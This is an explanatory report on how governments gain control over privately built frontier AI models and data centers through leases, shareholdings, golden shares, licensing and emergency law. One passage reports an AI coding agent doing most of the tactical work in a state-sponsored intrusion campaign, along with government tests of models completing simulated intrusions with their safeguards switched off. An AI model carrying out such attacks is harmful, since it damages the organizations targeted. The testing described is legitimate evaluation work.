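# Government control over privately built frontier AI systems and data centers

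## What is being controlled, and what control means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models and most of the data centers that run them. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the leading Chinese ones include Moonshot and Alibaba. Governments own very little of what these companies have built, but they can gain influence over it by leasing out land, buying shares, granting or withholding licenses, signing supply contracts and, in some circumstances, issuing orders. A partnership contract is an agreement in which a government gives a private AI builder money, land, permission or business in return for rights. The value of those rights depends on which asset they cover and what they allow the government to do with it.

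### The chain of assets behind a model

One party rarely holds every part of a frontier AI operation. A developer needs land with a grid connection, a data center, chips, and people who know how to train a model. Training produces the model weights. Customers use the model over the internet, and shareholders own the company that sells it.

OpenAI's data center at Abilene, Texas, involves at least six companies. Lancium, a developer, found the land and provides the power infrastructure, as Robb reported in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (2025). AEP Texas is the utility. Crusoe built the eight buildings. According to a press report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site, and Oracle agreed to lease it for 15 years. Baxtel, a data center directory, names Lancium as the landlord. Both accounts can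 be right if Crusoe and Blue Owl own the buildings and Lancium owns the land, but anyone negotiating over the site would want to check the deeds. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The research group Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts and puts the site's cost at $31.2 billion. Control is similarly divided at other sites, where a landowner or developer holds the land, a utility controls the grid connection, and a builder or cloud company owns the data center.

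Compute means the chips on which companies train and run models, and the data centers that house them. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are better placed because their parent companies own very large numbers of chips.

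Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, and a leaked copy cannot be recalled. Developers usually keep the weights secret, often on machines that belong to someone else. Some publish them, and Chinese companies now lead in this. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government gets the firmest control from weights it holds itself, because no vendor can later withdraw them. Holding weights does protect against withdrawal, but it does not help a government that wants the newest closed model or wants to keep a model away from others.

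Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to a server, which runs the model and returns the answers. The developer controls this access and can end it for one customer or for all of them. The cloud company that owns the servers may be able to do the same. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in The Cairo Review, suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier models for this reason.

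Nobody owns the skilled staff. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier developer for a few years, argues that much of their knowledge is tacit and that a government cannot seize it. In California, where employers cannot enforce non-compete agreements, researchers can move freely between companies. A government that took the current weights but lost the staff would soon have an outdated model. It does have some leverage over staff who work on visas. The same essay concedes that the staff's bargaining power may shrink as AI automates research, which would leave a small group of executives whom a government can pressure more easily.

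Founders, employees and investors own the developers' shares, and the biggest investors include the cloud companies. According to Grogan, by early 2026 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and both developers were spending heavily on their investors' clouds. A government with leverage over Amazon therefore has some leverage over Anthropic too.

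Governments mostly enter the AI supply chain as customers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) used incomplete public records to rank organizations by who supplies whom. Chip and infrastructure suppliers such as TSMC and Broadcom ranked near the top, while US federal agencies and the military ranked near the bottom. A buyer in that position can switch suppliers, but it needs a legal right to do more.

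### Five grades of control

Legal rights over these assets differ in strength. The table runs from the weakest grade to the strongest, and its examples are illustrations.

| Grade | What the holder may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right to know | Demand information, inspect or test | A developer must give an agency the results of its safety tests |
| Right to refuse (a veto) | Withhold consent, so that an action cannot lawfully go ahead | The owner of a data center cannot sell it to a foreign buyer unless the government agrees |
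| Right to direct | Order the company to do something | A cloud company must run a military job before its commercial ones |
| Temporary management | Run the asset for a time in place of its usual operator | A public body operates a data center after the operator goes bankrupt, until a successor is ready |
| Ownership | Hold the asset or the company, and choose who runs it | A state buys a developer outright and appoints its board |

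Even the government's right to know about AI systems can be short-lived. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and put them first, and lets the president allocate goods and services. President Biden used it in 2023 to require testing of AI models, but President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

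The holder of a veto can stop a sale or a release but cannot make the company build, release or repair anything. In practice, holders often give consent in exchange for promises from the company, and a company that needs the same consent every year may end up taking something close to instructions.

Temporary management usually rests on a step-in right, which is a contractual right to take over and run a facility after a specified failure. This suits a data center better than a developer, because a new operator can run the cooling plant and chips if it keeps the technicians, while a developer's research team might leave.

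Each right also covers only a particular asset. A public body that steps in at a data center gains the building and perhaps the use of the chips, but not a right to copy the weights on them. It may not even have a right to know which models are running there.

### Owning without deciding, and deciding without owning

The top grade in the table means full ownership, but a shareholding can give a government far less control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the common stock of the chipmaker Intel, which described the stake as passive. The government would have no seat on the board and no governance or information rights, and it would vote with the board on most matters, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The stake may still have given the government influence. Some analysts wondered whether companies hoping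 to please the president would order more of Intel's chips.

In June 2026, by contrast, the government did not need shares in Anthropic to stop two of its models. Anthropic disabled both for every customer on the day it received an export control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The two cases differ because the rights attach to different things. A share combines several rights, and a company can sell the claim on its profits while withholding board seats, information and, in effect, votes. A license requirement attaches to an activity, such as letting a foreign person use a model, and binds whoever carries it out, regardless of who owns the company.

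China's government relies on the same fact. The Cairo Review argues that the state has less need to seize private developers because it can steer them through model registration, data rules, public purchasing and the allocation of compute. The essay concludes that the contest is "no longer ownership but authority", meaning authority to decide when a model is safe enough to release. That seems right for release decisions, but it goes too far as a general rule, because an owner has powers that a licensing official lacks, such as dismissing the managers, redirecting the research and keeping the profits.

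### Contract, regulation and emergency law

A state can gain control by agreement, by withholding permission or by giving an order. Courts do not review these three routes equally.

A contract needs the company's agreement, so the government has to offer something the company wants. If the parties later disagree, a court or an arbitrator decides what the terms mean. Outsiders have much less chance of a hearing. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, argued that the Pentagon's recent purchases of shares in its suppliers are probably unlawful, and that ordinarily no court would get to rule on them. The company that took the money has little reason to sue, and other people usually lack standing, the personal stake in a dispute that a court requires of a plaintiff. Press found an exception only where the Pentagon also buys goods from the company,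 because a competitor can then protest the purchase.

Regulation can bind a company without its agreement. A statute forbids an activity without permission, and an agency decides that a particular company or product falls under the statute. Normally the company can ask a court whether the agency followed the required procedure and had adequate reasons. But Congress exempted most US export control from the general provisions on public rulemaking and judicial review, in a section of the US Code available on GovInfo. The Commerce Department can even impose a license requirement on one company by private letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. The company may still argue that the letter exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

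A regulator's power also depends on where the developers are. In one broad sample of 164 frontier models from 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 and American organizations released 68, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most other governments have no leading developer to license. They can bargain, and they can regulate what people sell and use on their own territory.

Emergency law lets the government control companies by issuing orders. A legislature grants the power in advance, and a president or minister then finds that the conditions for using it exist. Those conditions do not always include a declared emergency, and Title I of the Defense Production Act does not require one. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them first where this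 is necessary to promote national defense. The act once also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, Press notes. Some emergency statutes will not fit AI. Lawfare judged that courts would probably reject the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law, as a basis for government review of American companies' models.

Courts can review emergency orders, though often only after the government has acted. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills without a statute authorizing it, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

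Governments also use one kind of power to obtain another. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* observes that companies have formally consented to the Trump administration's shareholdings, but that some may have done so under duress. Officials indicated that they would permit a foreign takeover of U.S. Steel only if Washington received a stake, and so used the power to refuse permission to obtain an agreement. In February 2026 the defense secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's contract terms, a dispute that Rozenshtein analyzed in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). To judge how freely a company signed a partnership contract, it therefore helps to know what the government could have done without one.

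### Why the question became practical in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. It estimates that capital spending on AI across the industry was approaching $1 trillion a year. Companies building at this scale need grid connections, permits and imported chips, and often public finance. Governments control much of that supply and can ask for something in return.

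Military use gave governments a reason to want more than a customer's rights. Anthropic's Claude models were already in classified government systems when the company clashed with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. By June 2026, the National Security Agency, the US electronic espionage agency, was reportedly using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review predicts that a state that depends on a model in this way will demand assured access and the power to override the developer. Such dependence gives the company more bargaining power and the government more reason to use compulsion.

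The models had also become capable of hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the change from November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, so ordinary security practice still mattered a great deal. But attempts were becoming cheap. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt against a simulated company network at about £65.

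In July 2026, British and American government testers tried several models on a 32-step simulated intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off, finished it six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights, finished once in ten attempts. A government can order a company to cut off access to a closed model, but it has no comparable way to recall weights that people have already downloaded.

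## What governments get in return for land, power and public finance

A government that provides land, power or money for a data center secures its rights through a lease, loan or grant agreement, or by taking shares. Once it has signed, it has only those rights and its powers as a regulator.

### The Energy Department's sites

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 sites, including national laboratories and old uranium enrichment plants, where private companies might build AI data centers. The department wanted construction to start by the end of 2025 and operation to start by the end of 2027. It picked four of the sites in July 2025 and then asked for bids on each. The deadlines in the table come from the law firm Perkins Coie.

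| Site | Bids due | Chosen company | Planned data center | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | November 7, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | December 1, 2025 | None | None | Department turning bids down for now (August 2026) |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | December 6, 2025 | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Lease negotiations (July 2026) |
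| Paducah, Kentucky | January 30, 2026 | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 gigawatts | Department working to complete a lease (August 2026) |

Amentum, a government contractor, has so far won only the right to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The company plans 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, first from natural gas and later from advanced nuclear reactors.

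The roles at Paducah are more settled. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), Brookfield will develop and operate the data centers, NextEra will build and own the power plant, and two utilities will supply the electricity. The partners plan to invest more than $100 billion of private money and finish construction in 2031. Kentucky's Public Service Commission still has to approve the power contract, so a state regulator can hold up a project on federal land. The announcement does not specify the rent, lease length or grounds for termination. It quotes Kentucky congressman Andy Barr on "a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project", but does not explain what the government has committed to.

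Pounds (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*) reported that the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio. Portsmouth was on the original list of 16 sites but not among the four. It has still attracted the largest project, which Shillcock (2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*) described as a joint venture involving OpenAI, Nvidia, the Energy Department and the Japanese-owned developer SB Energy. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy for a 10-gigawatt campus, according to Kanchwala (*OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*), though Lilly (2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*) put it at 8 gigawatts. The figures may measure different things, such as total power and power for the computing equipment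 alone.

OpenAI's landlord at Portsmouth is therefore SB Energy. Any rights the department gets in its own lease will bind SB Energy, but they will bind OpenAI only if SB Energy has to include them in OpenAI's lease. The campus also covers land around the federal site, where the department may not be the landlord.

### What the two presidential orders asked for

In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141 directed the Energy and Defense departments to lease land for frontier AI data centers. Tenants would have had to pay the full cost, bring enough new clean power online to match their use, follow security standards that covered model weights, and help the government evaluate the national security risks of models developed on the sites.

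President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, which mainly aims to get projects built faster. It offers quicker environmental reviews, financial support and federal land to large projects, such as those that commit at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The January order would have used the lease to give the government a right to information about tenants' models. The July order does not require tenants to have their models evaluated, so each tenant has only the obligations in its own lease.

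The July order also told the defense secretary to lease suitable land on military bases by competition, and in October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases. Under the general statute on leasing military land (10 U.S.C. § 2667), a lease must allow the government to revoke it at any time, unless the secretary decides that leaving the clause out would promote national defense or the public interest. Few banks would lend billions against a lease with that clause, so a developer's lawyers will probably ask first for it to be left out.

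### The lease, clause by clause

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offered about 245 acres at Oak Ridge and detailed what the department wanted from a tenant. Federal purchasing rules did not apply because the department was acting as a landlord and did not commit to buying anything from the data center.

The tenant may use the land only for purposes that the lease expressly permits. The solicitation also bans activities that endanger workers, neighbors or government staff, harm site security, or conflict with environmental or land-use limits. None of these bans mentions AI models. A government lawyer might try to argue that the first one covers training a dangerous model, but it reads as a rule about the site. A government that wants a say over what its tenant trains should put that in the lease. Officials may enter the property at reasonable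 times, and at any time in an emergency, but the inspection clause does not give them a right to log in to the servers.

The security clause is much stronger. Each bidder had to submit a plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department reviews security for the life of the lease, can require changes to the plan, and can end the lease if a significant risk remains. These powers cover even risks that the parties did not foresee when they signed, so they come close to a right to direct how the tenant secures its site.

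Rules on foreign involvement apply to owners, staff and equipment. Bidders had to be organized under US law and have majority domestic ownership and control, which would apparently have excluded SB Energy, the developer at Portsmouth. The department may add lease clauses that require notice before a project partner changes its directors or borrows from a lender based in a "foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China and Russia. The tenant must also report internet-connected equipment from such a country, and anyone from there who will have physical or remote access to equipment. The department can effectively veto staff and suppliers, because it can insist that a particular person or company leave the project and the solicitation allows no appeal against its reviews.

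The tenant also needs written approval from the U.S. Department of Energy to transfer the lease or sublet, and the department may refuse for "any justifiable reason". AI projects often have a chain of tenants, as at Abilene, where Oracle leases the buildings and OpenAI uses the chips. On the department's land, each sublease would need approval. But a customer that only rents servers from a cloud company is probably not a subtenant, so one model developer could replace another without the department's approval. Bidders had to explain who would use the data center, so the department could name that user in the lease and require approval for a change.

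Most grounds for termination were left for the lease to define. Leases normally list events of default, such as unpaid rent, and give the tenant a set time, called a cure period, to fix the problem before the landlord can act. Thirty days is enough for a late payment, but a replacement for a large transformer can take years to arrive. A long cure period for a security failure, however, could leave an exposed site running for months. The parties can set different periods for different failures and allow the landlord to suspend operations immediately after a serious security breach.

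Termination is a poor remedy for a government that depends on the data center, because the site may shut down. A step-in right would let a public body take over and keep it running, but the general lease requirements at Oak Ridge do not include one. Such a right is also hard to draft well. If a public operator replaced Brookfield at Paducah, it would still need electricity from NextEra and the local utilities, and permission from the chips' owner to use them. The power, maintenance, software and chip contracts would all need clauses obliging suppliers to serve the new operator. The step-in clause should settle who pays the running costs and when the original operator gets the site back.

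When the lease ends, the tenant must demolish its buildings and restore the land at its own expense, unless the department decides to keep some or all of the buildings, which it can do without paying for them. Lawyers call this return of property to the landlord reversion. The department has the same choice if the lease ends early, which makes early termination a serious threat to a tenant that has just spent billions.

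The department might still gain less than it expects. Reversion covers structures and improvements, but a tenant would argue that servers are movable equipment. The department expected data centers to operate for ten years or more, by which time the original chips would be worth very little. The shell, cooling plant and power connection would keep more of their value. On one of the two Oak Ridge tracts, the tenant must finish decommissioning two years before the lease expires, so officials would need to decide well before then.

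### Reserved computing time

A government that wants to use AI as well as host it may care most about reserved computing time. The US Department of Energy was looking for projects that could support the Oak Ridge laboratory's own computing from as early as October 2028, but its solicitation only invited bidders to discuss providing computing to the department or its researchers. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same optional approach in Idaho. At Oak Ridge, an offer of computing could count toward the "return to the government", one of the two most important factors in choosing a winner, but the project had to be viable without such a deal.

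A bidder that offered computing time as rent could also lose access to cheap federal debt. The U.S. Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office can finance up to 80 percent of an energy project's eligible costs for up to 30 years. By law, the office generally cannot back a project that is expected to benefit from other federal support. The law makes an exception for projects on federal land, but only if the tenant pays full market rent entirely in cash, so rent paid in computing hours does not qualify. Separating a loan-financed power plant from the data center might solve the problem, since support for a fully separate part of a project may not count. The government and the bidder should settle loan eligibility before they agree on the form of the rent.

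A clause that reserves computing capacity for the government has to define how much it gets. A fixed number of chips loses value as the chips age, whereas a percentage of the site's capacity keeps pace with upgrades. On a 1-gigawatt campus, 5 percent would be 50 megawatts. The parties also need to agree who pays for the electricity, how much notice the government must give, and whether its work displaces that of paying customers. Without that priority, the government may find the machines full in the emergency it reserved them for. The government must also bring its own model or negotiate separately to use the tenant's.

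### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union bargains more with money than with land. It plans AI gigafactories, data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which private consortia would build with public help. The legal basis is the regulation that governs the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers. Under the 2021 version of that regulation, the joint undertaking owns the most powerful machines it buys, and the EU receives computing time in proportion to its share of the cost, up to half of the total.

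The Council of the EU amended the regulation in January 2026 to provide for gigafactories. The European Commission's proposal had capped the EU's contribution at 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure and required participating states to contribute at least as much. If the EU and the states each pay 17 percent, public money covers 34 percent and private investors provide the remaining 66 percent. The public funders receive computing time in return.

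This fixes in advance how much computing the public should get for its support, which Oak Ridge left to each bidder. It also gives up the kind of ownership the EU has over its supercomputers. A public body that pays for a third of a gigafactory and gets a third of the computing hours has no automatic say over the rest, which may include most of the commercial model training. If it wants safety tests or priority in an emergency, it has to put them in the funding agreement. Limits on participants controlled from outside the EU can keep the consortium European, but the chips will mostly come from American designers and remain subject to US export rules.

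### Support that brings little control

In Britain's AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, the government helps data center developers get planning permission and grid connections, and it has promised cheaper electricity in some zones. Private companies finance and own the data centers. Designating a zone does not in itself give ministers reserved computing time, a step-in right or a veto over the tenant. At Culham, the first zone, the UK Atomic Energy Authority owns land and can bargain for such rights as a landlord. On private land, the government's best opportunity to bargain is before the developer has planning permission and a grid connection. There is a reasonable case for asking little, since strict terms might send the investment to another country. But if ministers don't secure priority access at the start and want it later, they will have to buy it or legislate for it.

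Local governments in the United States also tend to bargain for money, and on federal land they may have little else to bargain for. One of the Oak Ridge tracts, for example, was exempt from local zoning. In a draft published for comment in November 2026, Pike County (2026) proposes a 15-year property tax exemption for each of up to 17 data center buildings on the Portsmouth campus. In return, SB Energy would make payments totaling $1.5 billion if it builds all 17. It would owe $120 million of this by September 2029 even if no building is running, and then about $5.4 million a year for each operating building.

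A small county can enforce a deal like this by checking dates and counting buildings, and it keeps the early payments if the project stalls. The payments give the county no say over what OpenAI does inside the buildings. But money may well be the better bargain, because the county has no obvious way to supervise an AI developer.

### How the rights fail

Secret terms are hard to enforce. Bidders at Oak Ridge could mark commercial information as confidential, and the U.S. Department of Energy decides what to release under the freedom of information law. Some secrecy is reasonable, for example about a data center's security plan. But if the terms covering default are also secret, people outside the department cannot tell whether it has the power to act, and officials can quietly let a breach pass. The department may share financial information with congressional committees that ask for it,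 but this helps only if a committee knows to ask.

Governments also need staff to use the rights they negotiate. Under the clauses on foreign involvement, a project with ten partners would have to report every change in any partner's board, along with many of the partners' new debts, investors and suppliers. Someone in the department has to read those notices and recognize any that matter. Pike County's draft agreement includes a project coordination fund, under which SB Energy would pay up to $6 million toward costs that the project creates for local government. The fund could pay for inspectors and lawyers if the final agreement counts their work as such a cost. Reserved computing time can also go unused if an agency has no engineers or approved software ready to use it.

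The most serious conflict is with lenders. Developers usually borrow much of the cost of a data center, and the lenders take the lease as security so they can transfer it to another operator if the developer defaults. They would lose that security if the landlord terminated the lease, so they commonly ask the landlord to sign a side agreement that gives them notice of any default, extra time to fix it, and a new lease if the old one ends. A government landlord that signs may be able to step in only after the lenders have declined to. Bankruptcy can delay the government further, because US law generally stops creditors and landlords from acting against a bankrupt company without the court's permission.

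At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy required its written approval before a tenant could pledge the lease or the project's income. Before giving that approval, the department should require lenders to accept its powers of emergency entry, its security orders and its right to approve a replacement tenant. The department could also lend to the project through its Loan Programs Office, which normally requires its debt to rank first or equal with other senior debt. That would strengthen its position but create a conflict of interest, because the department would want the project's revenue to continue even when, as landlord, it ought to close the site.

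At Portsmouth, Nvidia has agreed to back the financing of the first phase, which is 5 gigawatts according to Kanchwala and 4.25 according to Lilly. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and will be the exclusive chip supplier for that phase. A guarantor that pays a borrower's debt normally takes over the lender's claims, so if the project failed, Nvidia could have more influence than the Energy Department over who used the campus next.

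## Government shareholdings and golden shares

Shares give a government rights in a company wherever that company builds data centers or trains models, while a lease gives it rights over only one site. An ordinary shareholding mainly brings a claim on profits and some votes. A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto specified decisions, and it may have no economic value.

### What a shareholder can decide

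Shareholders vote on only a few matters, mainly the election of directors, mergers and changes to the company's charter. Directors and managers normally decide whether to train a model, release it or accept a military contract, so a government shareholder has to influence those decisions through the directors it helps to elect.

Most shareholder proposals need a simple majority, so a holder needs half of the votes to be sure of blocking one. A smaller stake is enough if the rules require a larger majority. Where a merger needs 75 percent approval, for example, anyone with more than 25 percent can stop it, and such a stake is called a blocking minority. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes a special law that gives the German state of Lower Saxony a blocking minority at Volkswagen with only 20 percent. Low turnout also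 increases a stake's share of the votes cast. If the holders of 70 percent of the shares vote, a 10 percent stake carries about 14 percent of the votes.

Some technology founders hold shares with extra votes. These shares let Mark Zuckerberg control Meta while owning a minority of its stock, so a government that bought a tenth of the company could not win a vote he opposed.

A stake does not automatically bring a board seat, so large investors negotiate for one. A director sees the company's plans early and can question the managers. The other directors can still outvote a single government appointee, who also owes legal duties to the company. A shareholder without a seat learns little more than the public does, although American company law lets shareholders inspect some internal records for a proper purpose. An agency that wants a developer's safety test results should therefore ask for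 them in a contract.

Governments sometimes also take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. A warrant carries no votes until the holder uses it to buy shares, which normally makes sense only if the market price is above the fixed price.

### Intel: a large stake with few rights

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the Commerce Department agreed in August 2025 to pay $8,869.8 million for up to 433.323 million shares, an average of $20.47 each. It paid $5,695 million for 274.583 million shares, or $20.74 each, and is due to pay $3,174.8 million for 158.74 million more, or $20 each. The whole holding came to 9.9 percent of the company, as Intel (2025) announced.

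Intel already expected this money. The larger sum consisted of grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The smaller sum comes from Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act program for military chips, and the corresponding shares are held in escrow until the government pays. If the program ends for whatever reason before the government has paid in full, the government receives half of the remaining shares for free and the other half are cancelled. If Intel received no Secure Enclave money, the government would have paid about $16.09 a share.

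The department's promise to vote with the board covers director elections as well as other proposals, and obliges it to oppose anything the board does not recommend. This strengthens the existing management. With 9.9 percent of the votes committed to the board, an investor opposing the board would need about 55.5 percent of the other votes to win, assuming everyone votes.

The department may vote freely on a proposal that would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is broad, and a government lawyer might stretch it to cover a merger with a foreign company, but it applies only when a matter reaches a shareholder vote.

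The government also gave up rights to get the shares. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal, five days later, Intel no longer has to meet project milestones to receive the grant money. It also no longer has to share cash from very profitable projects or follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires. The milestones came closer to a right to direct Intel than anything in the new shareholding. Intel still may not spend the grant on dividends or share buybacks, and it still faces limits on chipmaking in certain foreign countries and on research with certain foreign entities. Those limits come from the grant contract and the CHIPS Act, so they would apply even if the government had never bought a share.

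The government's strongest means of influence in the deal is a warrant to buy about 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry, the business that runs its chip factories. The warrant expires in August 2030. Intel can still sell the foundry, but a sale would be expensive for its other shareholders, and more so as the share price rises. At $95 a share, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $22.8 billion. A similar warrant could work for an AI developer, triggered by, for example, the sale of its research lab.

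Intel sold about 242 million new shares at $95 in August, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). At that price, the government's full holding was worth about $41 billion, more than four times what it had agreed to pay. But the new shares brought the government's stake down to roughly 8.2 percent, based on the 5,026 million shares that Intel (2026) reported outstanding in April plus the August sale. AI developers raise money far more often than Intel does. A government that wants to keep its percentage in one has to negotiate a right to buy part of each new issue.

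### U.S. Steel: vetoes without an economic stake

The government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share is a single one of a special class and pays nothing. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, lists what the government can block:

- cuts to the investment that Nippon Steel promised, which totals $11 billion
- a change of the company's name or headquarters
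- a move of its legal home outside the United States
- transfers of production or jobs abroad
- significant purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions on closing or idling existing American plants, and on trade, labor and foreign sourcing

The vetoes are stronger than a promise in a contract because they are in US Steel's charter. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* quotes a clause that voids any action taken without the required consent, so the government does not have to prove a loss or settle for damages.

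The charter also names Donald Trump personally. While he is president, consent must come from him or a person he chooses, and under any other president it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, as the Associated Press reported in *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The White House maintained that the share belongs to whoever is president, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's wording. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) gave the vetoes to an under secretary of commerce and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the government's board seat, which the companies had described as a seat for an independent director.

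The administration used the veto within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would close its steelworks at Granite City, Illinois, which employed 800 people. The administration refused consent and the company complied, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review. The comment defends golden shares as more flexible than fixed conditions, because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular action. It also argues that the U.S. Steel golden share is legally secure, because courts cannot review the president's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security. This would also make it hard for the company to challenge an unreasonable veto.

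European courts have been much less tolerant of golden shares. Britain popularized them in the 1980s when it privatized utilities and defense companies, and other European states copied them. According to ECGI, the EU's highest court ruled 18 times on such arrangements between 2000 and 2013, and only two survived. The court objected to broad, indefinite vetoes that deterred investors. In a Belgian energy case, it accepted a veto limited in scope and open to effective judicial review. A European government drafting a golden share in an AI company would need to define narrowly which decisions it could veto and give reasons that a court can check.

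The list of decisions covered by the government's golden share in U.S. Steel would be of little use at an AI developer, where the important decisions include publishing model weights, moving them abroad and selling the research team. Washington also obtained that share in exchange for permitting a foreign purchase, and a developer with no foreign buyer would not need such permission. Australia's approach does not depend on a sale. In 2025 the shipbuilder Austal agreed to give the government information and veto rights over its defense subsidiary, plus an option to buy that subsidiary if control of Austal changes. An AI developer could offer similar rights over a subsidiary that holds military versions of its models.

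### China's special management shares

China's version usually combines a stake of about 1 percent with a board seat, often in a subsidiary. Officials call these holdings special management shares. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. At a subsidiary of the social network Weibo, a similar investor got one of three board seats and a veto over certain content decisions and future fundraising. The state acquired golden shares at Alibaba and Tencent in 2023, ECGI reports, and may have a wider network of influence through layers of shareholdings.

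The state's best-documented shareholder rights at ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent concern media content in particular subsidiaries. A director of one subsidiary has no automatic say over an AI team in another, so the public evidence does not show that the state controls these companies' large AI models through its shares. It is unclear whether the state holds such shares in specialist developers such as Moonshot. It may not need them, since it can already steer developers through regulation.

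### Forty companies and the question of an exit

Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, counted 34 equity deals made by the US administration by October 2, 2026. Three weeks later, DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, counted 40. Both write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the policy. The companies work in fields including chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and the terms vary. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, reportedly planned to give the government a stake of about 1 percent in return for a quantum computing grant. Smitson thinks a Pentagon stake in tungsten looks like a golden share.

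In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) objects that these stakes, unlike past bailouts, are "bids for control, without an exit strategy". The contrast is fair. Lawfare recounts that Washington generally planned to hold its earlier stakes only until the crisis passed, including shares in a failing bank in 1984, shares in banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009, and warrants in airlines during the pandemic. Intel was not in that kind of rescue program, and its agreement sets no date by which the government must sell.

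However, the government has been free to sell its Intel shares since late August 2026, provided it uses broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells to many investors. Intel (2025) had already registered the shares for resale. The charge that the government is seeking control is also weak in Intel's case, because the department agreed to vote with the board and dropped the milestones. Klaassen's argument about informal influence is stronger, since Intel itself warned investors that the government's shareholding, together with its power over laws and regulations, might discourage other companies from doing deals with Intel.

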